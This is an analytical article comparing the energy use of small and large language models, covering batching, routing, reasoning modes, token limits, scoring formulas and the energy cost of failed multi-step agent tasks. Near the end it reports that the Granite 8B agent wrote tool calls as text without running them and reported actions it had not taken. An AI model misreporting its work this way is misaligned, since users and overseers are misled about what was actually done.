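| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B, Apple M4 Max | 71.3 | 0.00418 |

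Accuracy per watt, the share of queries answered well divided by the chip's average power draw, rose 5.3-fold in two years. Better models account for a factor of 3.1 and lower power draw for a factor of 1.7. But the measure doesn't account for how long an answer takes, so a chip that draws half the power for four times as long scores better while using twice the energy. The researchers also report accuracy per joule, which avoids this problem.

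### One user at a time

A laptop usually answers one person at a time, while a data centre can run the same small model for many people at once, so that each reading of the model's weights serves all of them. *Intelligence per Watt* takes most of its measurements with one request at a time, even on data-centre chips, so those measurements leave out the data centre's main advantage.

Even without that advantage, NVIDIA's B200 data-centre chip gave 1.6 to 2.3 times as many correct answers per joule as Apple's M4 Max when running the same models. In a separate test, raising the B200's batch size from 1 to 64 increased its correct answers per joule by a factor of 11 to 20. For Qwen3-8B, the energy per query fell from 6,449 joules to 548.

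By these figures, the batched B200 gave about 28 times as many correct answers per joule as the M4 Max with the same 8-billion-parameter model. That may overstate the gap, because the published results imply that the M4 Max drew about 350 watts, but the paper's range of power ratings for its main systems starts at 145 watts, which can only be the M4 Max's rating. At 145 watts, the ratio would be about 11.

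Yang and Armour measured the effect of batching on a server with eight H100s. They ran seven configurations one request at a time and compared them with a fully loaded server handling the same kinds of request. Single requests used 6.6 times as much energy per token on average, with a range of 2.9 to 18.5 times. The server generated tokens at about one-eleventh of the speed but still used about two-thirds of the power. The test covered only one type of server, so these ratios don't apply directly to a laptop.

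*Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) reports a similar effect for dense models. Serving 16 requests at once cut the energy per request to about a tenth. With a 70-billion-parameter model, though, the first token took 2.8 seconds or more for one request in 20.

Supporters of local models can reply that consumer devices include chips that use very little power. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B at 4 bits on an iPhone 16 Pro, an M4 Max and an RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation GPU:

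| Chip | Power (W) | Seconds per query | Joules per query | Accuracy (%) | Joules per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 9.5 | 36.8 | 350 | 38.0 | 920 |
| M4 Max | 240 | 3.5 | 840 | 44.5 | 1,888 |
| RTX 6000 Ada | 220 | 2.5 | 550 | 44.5 | 1,236 |

The phone used the least energy per correct answer, 920 joules, but it took more than half a minute per query and was less accurate. A batched B200 used only slightly more, about 950 joules, with Qwen3-8B, a larger model at higher precision. The B200 would presumably have used much less with the phone's smaller, more compressed model.

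A chip's power use can also look low because the measurement leaves out some of its components. Yang and Armour tested NVIDIA's GB10, a desktop chip with a power limit of 140 watts. When they counted only its GPU, the GB10 used 0.61 times as much energy as a high-end workstation card for the same work. The ratio rose to 1.03 when they counted the whole GB10 package, including its memory. The second comparison is fairer because the workstation card's reading already included memory.

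Local devices also avoid the energy that a provider uses for idle servers and cooling. In Google's figures for Gemini, the full service used 1.7 times the energy of its active chips. This saving is much smaller than the average 6.6-fold effect of batching. A laptop has some overhead too, which measurements of its GPU leave out.

Privacy and availability are stronger reasons to run a model locally, because they hold however much energy the model uses. A model on a person's own device works without an internet connection and doesn't have to send documents to a company. For a doctor's notes or a remote clinic, those advantages may well justify using some extra electricity.

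### Sending each request to the smallest adequate model

A service can use several models and a router, which is software that reads each request and sends it to a model that should be able to handle it, ideally the one that uses the least energy. Siddiqui, Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Measured Joules, Learned Routes*, give an example of what a good router could save. They asked several models for the average of three people's guesses at the number of jelly beans in a jar. Qwen2.5-0.5B got it right using 82 joules, and DeepSeek-R1 8B got it right using 2,864. Llama 3.1 8B used 638 joules and got it wrong.

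Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated routing for a day with 80.2 million queries. Four small models ran on M4 Max chips, one request at a time, and Qwen3-235B ran on an H200 with a batch of 16. A perfect router reduced energy use by 80.4 percent compared with sending every query to the large model. A router that was right 80 percent of the time reduced it by 64.3 percent, and one that was right 60 percent of the time reduced it by 48.4 percent.

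These savings look too high. The perfect router sent 80.7 percent of the queries to small models, so it could hardly save more than 80.7 percent of the energy unless those queries were unusually demanding. A saving of 80.4 percent implies that a small model used less than half a percent of the large model's energy per query. That gap is far bigger than even Belcak and colleagues claim, and the small models ran on the less efficient chip.

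The simulation also seems to leave out the extra energy that routing mistakes can use. Each imperfect router's saving is almost exactly its accuracy multiplied by the perfect router's saving, which would be right if every misrouted query went straight to the large model. In practice, a small model may first use energy on a bad answer, and something must then detect that the answer is bad.

The simulation also does not show that the queries should leave the data centre. It compares small models on local chips with a large model in a data centre, but does not test small models running in batches in a data centre. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the saving mainly to the smaller models, not to the local hardware. *Creating Power Flexibility in Datacenters via Query Routing* (2026) proposes routing easy queries to smaller models inside the data centre, which would keep the benefit of batching.

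Tests with measured energy give a more mixed picture. Siddiqui and colleagues ran nine models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on questions from seven benchmarks, and recorded every model's accuracy and GPU energy on every question. They then used these records to see how different routers would have done on 913 questions that the routers had not seen in training:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Joules per question |
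|---|---|---|
| Always the smallest model | 18.9 | 92 |
| Always Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 | 282 |
| Siddiqui and colleagues' main router | 60.9 | 1,692 |
| UniRoute, an earlier router | 61.8 | 2,192 |
| Nearest-neighbour router | 79.0 | 3,698 |
| Always DeepSeek-R1 8B | 79.1 | 4,128 |
| Always DeepSeek-R1 32B | 73.5 | 5,112 |

Always using Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate than two of the three routers and used about a sixth of the energy or less. The nearest-neighbour router, which picks the model that did best on similar questions, matched the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 8B and used about 10 percent less energy. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5-7B scored only 26.2 percent on one benchmark, so it would be a poor choice for a service that receives many questions of that kind. Their energy figures exclude the energy used to run the router and load models, which would reduce the savings from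 routing.

The test also shows why the share of requests a small model can handle does not reliably indicate how much energy it saves. Problems from one mathematics benchmark made up about 13 percent of the questions but accounted for more than half of the energy used under the main router.

Suppose a service moves 80 percent of its requests to a model that uses a twentieth of the energy per request. The service would save 76 percent of its energy if those requests had accounted for 80 percent of its use, but 38 percent if they were short, easy requests that had accounted for only 40 percent. The service must also keep both models in memory. With fewer requests, the large model may run in smaller batches and use more energy per request, unless the operator switches off some of the large model's servers.

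## Whether small models use less energy at equal quality

Replacing a large model with a small one saves energy only if the small model does the job about as well. The energy a model uses on an answer is roughly the number of tokens it writes times the energy per token. Small models usually use less energy per token, but some write long answers, and weak ones waste energy on wrong answers.

### Comparing models by score and energy

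Yang and Armour published the broadest comparison of this kind in October 2026. They tested 86 open-weight checkpoints (sets of weights that anyone can download) from eleven model families, ranging from 0.8 billion to 400 billion parameters. Half were dense and half were mixture-of-experts models. They counted a checkpoint that runs both with and without reasoning mode as two configurations, which made 134 in all.

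Yang and Armour ran each configuration on seven tests covering instruction following, general knowledge, science, two levels of mathematics, programming and tool use. The server always had more requests waiting than it could process at once, which kept the batches large. They averaged the seven scores, but combined the energy figures with a geometric mean, the seventh root of the product of all seven, so that the longest tests would not dominate the result.

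The main comparison divides the models into three groups by the memory they need. The smallest models ran on an RTX 5090, a desktop card with 32 GB of memory. The middle group ran on an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 96 GB, and the largest models ran on eight H100s. Each group has its own Pareto frontier.

Only 21 of the 82 configurations in this comparison were on a frontier. Depending on the group, the others used a median of 2.6 to 4.8 times as much energy as an alternative that scored at least as well. The largest gap was 27-fold: IBM's Granite 4.2 30B scored 77.6 with reasoning mode on and used 1,307 watt-hours per test, while Google's Gemma 4 26B scored 79.5 with reasoning off and used 49. The two models have similar total parameter counts, but Gemma activates only about 4 billion parameters per token and did not write out long reasoning.

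These results are fairly stable. Yang and Armour recalculated the frontiers 2,000 times with random variation in the scores and energy, and 18 of the 21 configurations stayed on the frontier at least 85 percent of the time. They also ran the middle group on four kinds of hardware. The same work took up to about four times as much energy on some hardware as on others, but the order of the models hardly changed.

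The energy figures cover only the GPUs and come from busy servers, so they don't describe a laptop with one user. The study includes no closed models and none above 400 billion parameters, which leaves out the strongest ones. Each group ran on different hardware, so the figures for the smallest and largest models aren't directly comparable.

### How much size explains

Yang and Armour ranked the models by energy use and compared that ranking with rankings by size, measured in active parameters, and by tokens written. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between energy and tokens written was 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the group. The correlation between energy and active parameters was 0.28 to 0.52.

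Size may still matter. Much of the correlation with tokens arises because configurations with reasoning mode on generate many more tokens than those with it off. Within each group, differences in energy per token mattered about as much as differences in output length.

Token counts can also be a poor guide to energy use. On the RTX 5090, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-E2B generated almost the same number of tokens, but Gemma-3-12B used 23 times as much energy. Size doesn't fully explain the gap either, since Gemma-3-12B has 12 billion parameters and Gemma-4-E2B effectively uses about 2 billion, a sixfold difference. Memory probably contributed, because at 16 bits, 12 billion parameters take up 24 of the card's 32 GB, which leaves little room for KV caches and so limits the batch size.

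In 18 to 24 percent of all model pairs, the model that wrote fewer tokens used more energy. When Yang and Armour redrew the frontiers with tokens in place of energy, only 10 of the 25 models on the energy frontiers remained. The token-based frontiers left out models that write many tokens at little energy each, such as Gemma 4 26B, and included a version of Qwen3-235B that writes few tokens but uses about 3 joules for each.

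Model size affects energy use most when all the models write answers of similar length. In their study of replies to "thank you", Delavande and colleagues also ran five Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and limited every reply to 256 tokens. The larger models wrote somewhat longer replies, but size affected energy much more than length did. In Yang and Armour's tests, by contrast, the limits ranged from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and the wordier configurations wrote 6 to 14 times as much as the terser ones.

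Total parameter count can be an especially poor guide to energy use. Among the 29 configurations that solved at least 80 percent of the problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning effort used the least energy per correct answer, 1.5 watt-hours. It has 5.1 billion active parameters. GLM-4.7, which has 355 billion parameters, 32 billion of them active, used the most, 50 watt-hours. The two ran on different hardware, so the models alone may not account for the 33-fold gap. Someone who considered only models with fewer than 10 billion total parameters would have ruled out GPT-OSS-120B.

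A mixture-of-experts model keeps this advantage only if it fits in the GPU's memory. Yang and Armour ran two large Qwen models on a single GPU, one with 57 percent of its weights in the CPU's memory and the other with 91 percent. The models used 1.8 to 7.2 times as much energy per token as expected from the trend among models that fit.

### Reasoning mode

Across Yang and Armour's 44 pairs, turning on reasoning mode multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average but raised the score by a median of only 4.5 points. The score fell in eight pairs.

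The gain from reasoning mode depended heavily on the model family. NVIDIA's Nemotron models gained a median of 20.6 points and the GLM models 12.0, while the Qwen models lost 0.7. All eight pairs whose scores fell were Qwen models. Models that already did well without reasoning mode generally gained less.

The highest-scoring configuration in every group had reasoning mode on, but only 6 of the 21 configurations on the frontiers did. In each group, a configuration without reasoning came within five points of the top score and used between a sixth and a quarter of the energy. Two of these, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B, were among the largest models in their groups. This suggests that people who want to save energy should try turning off reasoning mode before switching to a smaller model that needs it.

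Reasoning mode helps more on hard mathematics. Zeng, Hua and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with reasoning on and off, using the same weights, in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026). Reasoning raised accuracy from 53.0 to 77.1 percent and average answer length from 1,943 to 8,728 tokens, or about 280 more tokens per question for each percentage point gained.

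### Output limits

A benchmark must limit the length of a model's answers, and that limit can determine which model appears more efficient. In Yang and Armour's tests, turning on reasoning mode raised the share of answers that reached the limit from 3 percent to 17 percent. An answer cut off before its conclusion counts as wrong, even though the model has already used energy to produce it.

The token limit explains at least part of Qwen's poor results. In the four Qwen configurations whose scores fell the most with reasoning, it cut off 25 to 62 percent of answers. If those answers had been right as often as the completed ones, the four would have scored between 78 and 88. Yang and Armour call this estimate optimistic, since a model is more likely to run out of tokens on a hard question. The estimate also leaves out the energy needed to finish the answers.

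They then let four reasoning configurations write up to 128,000 tokens. Compared with the usual limit of 32,000, accuracy on AIME rose by 7 to 25 points, and energy use rose by a factor of 1.1 to 6.1. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the least accurate of the four at 32,000 tokens and the most accurate at 128,000. In the last doubling of the limit, each additional point on AIME took 1 more watt-hour per attempt with Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and 239 more with GLM-5.3-Flash.

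Later tokens also used more energy than earlier ones, because the growing KV caches left room for fewer requests. The last 8,000 tokens of output used 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as the first 8,000.

Zeng and colleagues found even larger changes in rank. They let six models write up to 256,000 tokens on mathematics problems, then recalculated the scores as if every answer above a lower limit were wrong. Three of the six show the pattern:

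| Model | Average tokens, no lower limit | Accuracy (%), no lower limit | Accuracy (%), limit of 8,000 | Accuracy (%), limit of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 18,099 | 92.2 | 38.5 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4,844 | 91.4 | 73.8 | 31.1 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 13,907 | 87.3 | 63.2 | 40.9 |

Qwen-3.6-Plus was the most accurate of the six models before the token limit was lowered and the least accurate at a limit of 2,000 tokens. Step 3.5 Flash moved from last place to first. The recalculation is somewhat harsh, because a model told its limit might write less.

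Unequal token limits can make a small model look better than a large one. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to reason more briefly and report that it beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by 62.7 percent to 54.4. However, they had limited Gemini's thinking to 2,048 tokens, while Qwen could write up to 8,192. When they raised Gemini's limit to 8,192, it scored 88.0 percent and wrote an average of 2,581 tokens. They acknowledge this result and base their case for the small model on its lower price.

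### Saving energy without a smaller model

The same training suggests that a model may waste much of its energy on unnecessary text. It penalises answers that run too long, except for the parts where the model is most confident. Qwen3-8B's average answer shrank from 6,252 tokens to 1,476, while its accuracy rose slightly, from 61.9 to 62.7 percent. Zeng and colleagues did not measure energy, but a model of the same size that writes less than a quarter as many tokens should use far less.

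Cutting answers short without retraining the model lowers its accuracy. A limit of 2,048 tokens reduced Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 62.4 to 31.9 percent. After retraining, the model wrote answers of about that length with 61 to 62 percent accuracy.

Lowering precision saves less energy, but more reliably. Yang and Armour compared 28 pairs of models that differed only in whether the developer had stored the weights in 16 bits or in FP8, an 8-bit format. The FP8 version used less energy in 27 pairs, and the median change in score was a loss of 0.15 points. The average saving was 31 percent on the RTX PRO 6000, 21 percent on the H100s and 16 percent on the RTX 5090. These figures apply to full batches. With small batches, FP8 can use more energy than 16-bit weights, as it did in Chung and colleagues' tests.

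Newer models can also do better at the same size. Yang and Armour looked at 30 cases where a developer replaced a model with a successor of about the same size. The successors scored 7.6 points higher for roughly the same energy without reasoning mode, but with reasoning mode on they scored 1.3 points lower and used 6 percent less energy. A comparison between a new small model and an old large one therefore partly measures progress between generations. The study includes few models from before mid-2025, so it can't establish a long-term trend.

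### When the smaller model writes more

A small model can lose part of its advantage by writing longer answers and getting fewer of them right. Zeng and colleagues report token counts and accuracy for Qwen models on four sets of mathematics problems. In their first set of results, Qwen3-0.6B averages 8,723 tokens per answer at 43.8 percent accuracy, while Qwen3-4B averages 6,155 tokens at 65.7 percent. Dividing tokens by accuracy gives about 19,900 tokens per correct answer for the smaller model and 9,400 for the larger. The smaller model writes 2.1 times as many, so it uses less energy per correct answer only if it uses less than 47 percent as much energy per token.

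The two models probably did not have the same output limit in those results. The paper gives a limit of 8,192 tokens, but Qwen3-0.6B's answers to the AIME problems averaged 12,569. A later table in the paper puts both models under the 8,192-token limit, and the appendix adds Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a version that answers without reasoning mode:

| Model and test | Average tokens | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per correct answer |
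|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, first results | 8,723 | 43.8 | 19,900 |
| Qwen3-4B, first results | 6,155 | 65.7 | 9,400 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, limit of 8,192 | 5,890 | 40.7 | 14,500 |
| Qwen3-4B, limit of 8,192 | 6,132 | 62.4 | 9,800 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, limit of 8,192 | 3,600 | 71.7 | 5,000 |

With the same limit, Qwen3-0.6B's answers are slightly shorter than Qwen3-4B's, but it writes about 1.5 times as many tokens per correct answer because it gets fewer questions right. It writes 2.9 times as many tokens per correct answer as Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

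Whether the smaller model saves energy also depends on energy per token, which Zeng and colleagues did not measure. Qwen3-0.6B has about a seventh as many parameters as Qwen3-4B, but energy per token doesn't fall in proportion to parameter count. When Yang and Armour ran one request at a time on eight H100s, a model with 12 billion active parameters used 9.8 joules per token and a dense model with 70 billion used 33. The smaller model had about a sixth as many active parameters but used 30 percent as much energy per token.

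If each Qwen3-0.6B token also took 30 percent as much energy as a 4B token, the smaller model would use 44 percent as much energy per correct answer as Qwen3-4B under the same limit. It would use 86 percent as much as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small saving given how many more questions it gets wrong. If each token took 80 percent as much energy, as might happen on a chip that is mostly idle while it waits for software, Qwen3-0.6B would use more energy per correct answer than either 4B model.

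Extra tokens also make the user wait longer. In the first results, Qwen3-0.6B generates 42 percent more tokens than Qwen3-4B, so it must generate them 1.42 times as fast to finish in the same time. If both models took 10 milliseconds per token, the smaller one would take 87 seconds and the larger one 62. At 5 milliseconds per token, the smaller model would finish in 44 seconds. Even at that speed, a user who retried until the answer was right would wait an average of 100 seconds with the smaller model, compared with 94 seconds with the larger one at 10 milliseconds per token.

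Measurements on real hardware show the same effect between models of equal size. Powers, Seum and Slhoub (2026), in *More Accurate or More Efficient?*, ran Google's Gemma 3 4B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B on one workstation, with Qwen3's reasoning mode turned off. On 644 mathematics problems for 13- and 14-year-olds, Gemma 3's median answer had 322 tokens and took 6.9 seconds. Qwen3 produced tokens faster, but its median answer had 1,131 tokens and took 16.3 seconds.

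### Scores that combine accuracy and speed

In *Task-Specific Efficiency Analysis*, Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared 16 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on five tasks. They scored each model with the Performance-Efficiency Ratio (PER), which combines quality and resource use, and concluded that models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters had the best ratios on every task.

To calculate the ratio, they first convert accuracy, throughput, memory and latency to a scale from 0, for the worst of the 16 models, to 1, for the best:

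rescaled value = (value − worst value) / (best value − worst value)

They then take the geometric mean:

PER = (accuracy × throughput × memory × latency)^(1/4)

Cao and colleagues chose the geometric mean partly to stop a strength in one area from hiding a weakness in another. It fully prevents this only when a rescaled value is 0, which makes the whole score 0. Otherwise, strengths can still compensate for weaknesses. For example, a model with an eighth of another's rescaled accuracy gets the same PER if its other three rescaled values are each twice as high, because 2 × 2 × 2 is 8.

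Their results for GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems for schoolchildren, show how far this can go:

| | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Rescaled | Llama-3.1-70B | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 37.7 | 0.043 | 92.0 | 1 |
| Tokens per second per GPU | 7,927 | 1 | 48 | 0.0024 |
| Memory (MB) | 1,024 | 1 | 17,920 | 0.029 |
| Milliseconds per token | 0.15 | 1 | 2.79 | 0.41 |
| PER | | 0.45 | | 0.07 |

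The small model gets more than six in ten problems wrong, yet its score is about six times that of a model that gets fewer than one in ten wrong.

Another problem with the rescaling is that each model's score depends on which other models are in the comparison. Qwen2.5-0.5B's rescaled accuracy is above 0 only because Llama-2-13B did slightly worse on GSM8K, with 35.3 percent. Without Llama-2-13B, Qwen2.5-0.5B would have the lowest accuracy, so its PER would drop from 0.45 to 0 and it would fall from fifth place to joint last. Cao and colleagues defend the rescaling by saying they care more about the ranking than the exact values, but removing Llama-2-13B would change the ranking too.

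The four quantities also overlap, and none of them measures energy. Only one measures quality, while throughput and latency both measure speed, so a fast model gets credit twice. The memory figures match two bytes per parameter divided by the number of GPUs, so they measure model size and leave out the KV cache. This division favours the large models, which ran on up to eight GPUs.

At least one of the results appears to be a misprint. Cao and colleagues list Mistral-7B at 3,907 tokens per second on GSM8K, but its published PER fits a value of about 391.

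The underlying measurements support small models better than the composite score does. In judging whether film reviews were positive, Qwen2.5-0.5B was the smallest, fastest and most accurate of the 16 models, with 92 percent accuracy, so choosing it for that task doesn't require a composite score. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B was nearly as accurate as the older Qwen2.5-72B (79.9 versus 80.8 percent) and produced 60 times as many tokens per second per GPU.

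### When wrong answers do harm or go unnoticed

Energy per correct answer avoids the arbitrary weights of a composite score and shows when a model saves energy by answering badly. But it counts only the electricity wasted on a wrong answer and leaves out any other consequences of the error.

Powers and colleagues' results show what this leaves out. On the school mathematics problems, Gemma 3 gave 4.84 correct answers per watt-hour and Qwen3 gave 1.42, so by this measure Gemma 3 was 3.4 times as efficient. It was also less accurate:

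| Per 1,000 questions | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| GPU energy (Wh) | 140 | 553 |
| Wrong answers | 325 | 217 |

Choosing Qwen3 would use 413 more watt-hours and prevent 108 wrong answers, or 3.8 watt-hours per wrong answer prevented. At the 20 cents per kilowatt-hour that Yang and Armour assume, preventing each one costs less than a tenth of a cent in electricity. Few teachers would accept a wrong answer to save so little if it gave a pupil a false idea of how to solve an equation.

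The calculation can be written as:

total cost per question = cost of energy + share of answers that are wrong × share of errors nobody catches × harm per uncaught error

If users catch half of the errors without any loss, the energy used per uncaught error prevented doubles to 7.6 watt-hours, which is still tiny. If they catch all of them, only the energy matters and Gemma 3 is the better choice. The calculus problems involved no trade-off between accuracy and energy, because Gemma 3 was more accurate than Qwen3 (86 percent versus 79) and used less energy.

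These energy figures are rough because Powers and colleagues estimated GPU energy from about two readings per second and did not record the exact GPU or the precision of the models. But even if electricity use were ten times the estimate, the electricity needed to prevent an error would cost less than a cent.

Energy per correct answer equals the average energy needed to get a right answer only if the user can recognise a right answer and every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose a model always solves the same 40 percent of problems and never solves the rest. Its energy per correct answer is 2.5 times its energy per attempt, but retrying will never solve the other 60 percent.

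Checking answers also takes energy or time. Running code against a set of tests uses little energy, but a person may need several minutes to check a summary of a contract, and checking it with a larger model could use as much energy as the small model saved.

Setting a minimum accuracy before comparing energy avoids much of this difficulty. Yang and Armour plot the lowest energy per correct AIME answer among the configurations that reach each level of accuracy. With a minimum of 5 percent accuracy, it is 0.54 watt-hours. With a minimum of 80 percent, it is 1.5 watt-hours, nearly three times as much.

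## Whether small models use less energy on tasks of many steps

A minimum accuracy is easy to set for a single question, but an agent may need dozens of correct steps in a row. To change a booking, for example, it may have to read the record, check the policy, call the payment system and send a confirmation. If one step goes wrong, the customer doesn't get the new booking, even though the model used energy on every call. The usual argument for small models in agents is based on energy per token or per call, which leaves out the energy used on failed tasks.

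### The crossover length

In *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026), Siraj and Barbati compare models by the energy they use per completed task. In their basic model, each step uses energy e and succeeds with probability ρ, independently of the other steps. A task of L steps succeeds only if every step does, so an attempt succeeds with probability ρ^L. Each attempt uses L × e, and an agent that repeats failed attempts until one succeeds needs 1/ρ^L attempts on average. Therefore:

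energy per completed task = L × e / ρ^L

Limiting retries doesn't change this result, because it reduces expected energy use and the expected number of completed tasks in the same proportion.

To find where a small model, a, and a larger one, b, use equal energy, we set their two expressions equal. The L in front cancels:

e_a / ρ_a^L = e_b / ρ_b^L

Rearranging gives (ρ_b / ρ_a)^L = e_b / e_a, and taking logarithms gives the crossover length:

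L = ln(e_b / e_a) / ln(ρ_b / ρ_a)

If the small model uses less energy per step but is less reliable, it uses less energy in total on tasks shorter than this length and more on longer ones.

Siraj and Barbati's example has a small model that gets 95 percent of steps right and a large one that gets 99 percent right but uses ten times as much energy per step. If a step of the small model uses one unit of energy, the formulas give:

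| Steps | Success rate, small (%) | Success rate, large (%) | Energy per completed task, small | Energy per completed task, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 99 | 1.05 | 10.1 |
| 20 | 36 | 82 | 56 | 245 |
| 56 | 5.7 | 57 | 990 | 983 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 37 | 16,900 | 2,730 |

The small model's energy advantage falls from tenfold to about fourfold at 20 steps and disappears at around 56 steps. At 100 steps, the small model uses six times as much energy as the large one.

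At the crossover, the small model succeeds only once in about 18 attempts. This follows from the formula, under which a model that uses a tenth of the energy per step uses less energy overall until it succeeds a tenth as often as the larger model. Most users would give up on the small model at much shorter task lengths, because someone has to wait for the failed attempts and undo any damage they cause.

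The crossover is also very sensitive to the small model's reliability. If it got 98 percent of steps right instead of 95, the crossover would move from 56 steps to 227.

The same formula works for time, usually with a different crossover. If the small model took half as long per step, it would stop being faster at about 17 steps. Between 17 and 56 steps, it would use less energy but make the user wait longer.

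### A pilot with 15 models

Siraj and Barbati tested the formula on 15 open-weight models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, using a desktop graphics card with 16 GB of memory. They wrote two synthetic tasks of 150 steps. In the order task, the agent keeps a running total while a customer adds and removes items. In the tools task, the agent must answer each request with the one correct tool call. For example, to refund every vase in an order, it must remember how many vases the order now contains.

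Each model attempted 15 versions of each task. Every step has one right answer, so a run that first goes wrong at step 40 counts as a success for tasks of up to 39 steps. The model that used the least energy per completed task changed with the length:

| Model | Order task (steps) | Tools task (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 to 2 | 1 to 4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | – | 5 to about 20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 to about 100 | – |
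| Ministral 3 3B | – | about 20 to 30 |
| Ministral 3 8B | – | about 30 to 55 |
| Qwen3 8B | more than about 100 | – |
| Qwen3.8 27B | – | more than about 55 |

At 20 steps of the order task, Llama 3.2 3B used 0.39 kilojoules per completed task, about a tenth of the 4.2 kilojoules that Qwen3.8 27B used. But at 100 steps, Qwen3 1.7B used 39 kilojoules, almost four times as much as Qwen3 8B.

The kind of task mattered as much as its length. At 20 steps of the tools task, Llama 3.2 3B used 3.7 kilojoules and the 27-billion-parameter model again used 4.2, so the smaller model's tenfold advantage had almost disappeared. The 3.7 figure comes from only two or three successful runs. The tools task was much harder than the order task. The most reliable model made a mistake about once in 80 steps, compared with once in 2,000 in the order task.

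For 72 of the 88 observed crossovers, the formula's prediction fell within the 95 percent confidence interval. In the order task, for example, Llama 3.2 3B used 30 joules per step with 98.78 percent reliability, and Qwen3 8B used 91 joules with 99.80 percent. The formula predicts a crossover at 107 steps, and the observed one was at 94. In 8 of the 16 misses, a model had no successful runs left before the predicted length.

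This is a fairly weak test. Some of the intervals are wide (one runs from 23 to 88 steps), which makes it easier for a prediction to fall inside. Siraj and Barbati also estimated each model's reliability from the same runs that produced the crossovers, so the pilot shows that the formula describes these runs, but not yet that it can predict new ones. They plan a test on separate tasks.

### What a failed attempt really uses

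The basic formula assumes a constant error rate, constant energy per step and failed attempts that run to the end. None of these assumptions held exactly. In the order task, several mid-sized models made their errors later than a constant rate implies, and their success rates differed from the formula's predictions by 30 to 45 percentage points. Energy per step also grew as the conversation lengthened. Over 150 steps, it rose up to fourfold for the smallest models but by a quarter or less for the largest, so the crossover tends to come after fewer steps.

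Stopping at the first error has the opposite effect. If software could detect every mistake immediately, the energy per completed task would fall to e × (1/ρ^L − 1) / (1 − ρ). In the example with 95 and 99 percent reliability, the crossover would move from 56 steps to about 81.

Real agents often use more energy than the formula assumes, because a failing agent keeps trying. In *AgentStop*, Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent on a laptop with a Qwen model that has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. They tested it on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The agent used an average of 1.47 watt-hours on each of the 94 problems it solved and 3.00 on each of the 406 it failed.

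The failed runs therefore used 90 percent of the energy. Dividing the total energy by the 94 solved problems gives 14.4 watt-hours each, almost ten times what a successful run used. If failed runs had used only as much energy as successful ones, the figure would have been 7.8 watt-hours.

AgentStop, a program by Pham and colleagues, tries to save some of this energy by predicting which runs will fail. It measures how confident the language model was in its least certain tokens, how much it wrote at each step, and how far each step repeated the one before. A small statistical model then uses these measurements to estimate the probability of success, which takes negligible energy. On the coding problems, stopping runs at step 5 cut wasted energy by up to 18 or 19 percent and ended fewer than 5 percent of the runs that would have succeeded.

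More than four fifths of the waste remained. A simpler rule, stopping every run at step 60, would also save energy, because the agent could continue to step 100 but no run succeeded after step 60. Pham and colleagues left out the energy used after step 60, so their saving is in addition to what this limit would save.

They also compared AgentStop with switching to a smaller model, on a set of questions that require the agent to search several web documents:

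| Method | Accuracy (%) | Energy used on failed runs (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-30B with AgentStop | 61 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21 | 65.6 |

Qwen3-4B wasted slightly more energy than the larger model did with AgentStop, and it answered a third fewer questions correctly. This comparison leaves out any energy that the smaller models saved on the questions they got right. But small models may benefit less from this kind of early stopping. With Qwen3-1.7B, AgentStop's predictions were no better than guesses, because the model was about as confident in its failed runs as in its successful ones.

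### Energy per successful goal

Retries help only when something detects the failure. Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *Energy per Successful Goal*, distinguish goals an agent finishes from goals it achieves. Their agent retried after a timeout, a server error or a reply it couldn't parse, but not after a wrong answer, because it had no way to recognise one. They divide the total energy of all attempts, including those on goals the agent never achieved, by the number of goals achieved.

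They had four models work through the same 30 conversations, in which the agent had to make several tool calls:

| Model | Finished (%) | Achieved (%) | Joules per goal | Joules per successful goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 96 | 86 | 983 | 1,145 |
| Granite 8B | 100 | 0 | 1,860 | – |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 96 | 78 | 2,223 | 2,834 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 100 | 76 | 3,458 | 4,546 |

Granite, the smallest of the four, used the second-least energy per goal and finished every conversation, but it achieved none of the goals. In the runs the researchers checked by hand, it had written its tool calls as text without running them, or reported actions it had not taken. Qwen3 30B, a mixture-of-experts model, used the least energy per success although it has the most parameters.

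Another comparison, by Panigrahy and colleagues, produced 12 rankings of TinyLlama, which has about 1 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 30B. TinyLlama, the smallest, used the least energy per goal in eight rankings, but the least per successful goal in only two of those eight. In the other six, Qwen3 30B used less energy per successful goal than TinyLlama. TinyLlama is an older model and ran on different software, so size alone doesn't explain the result.

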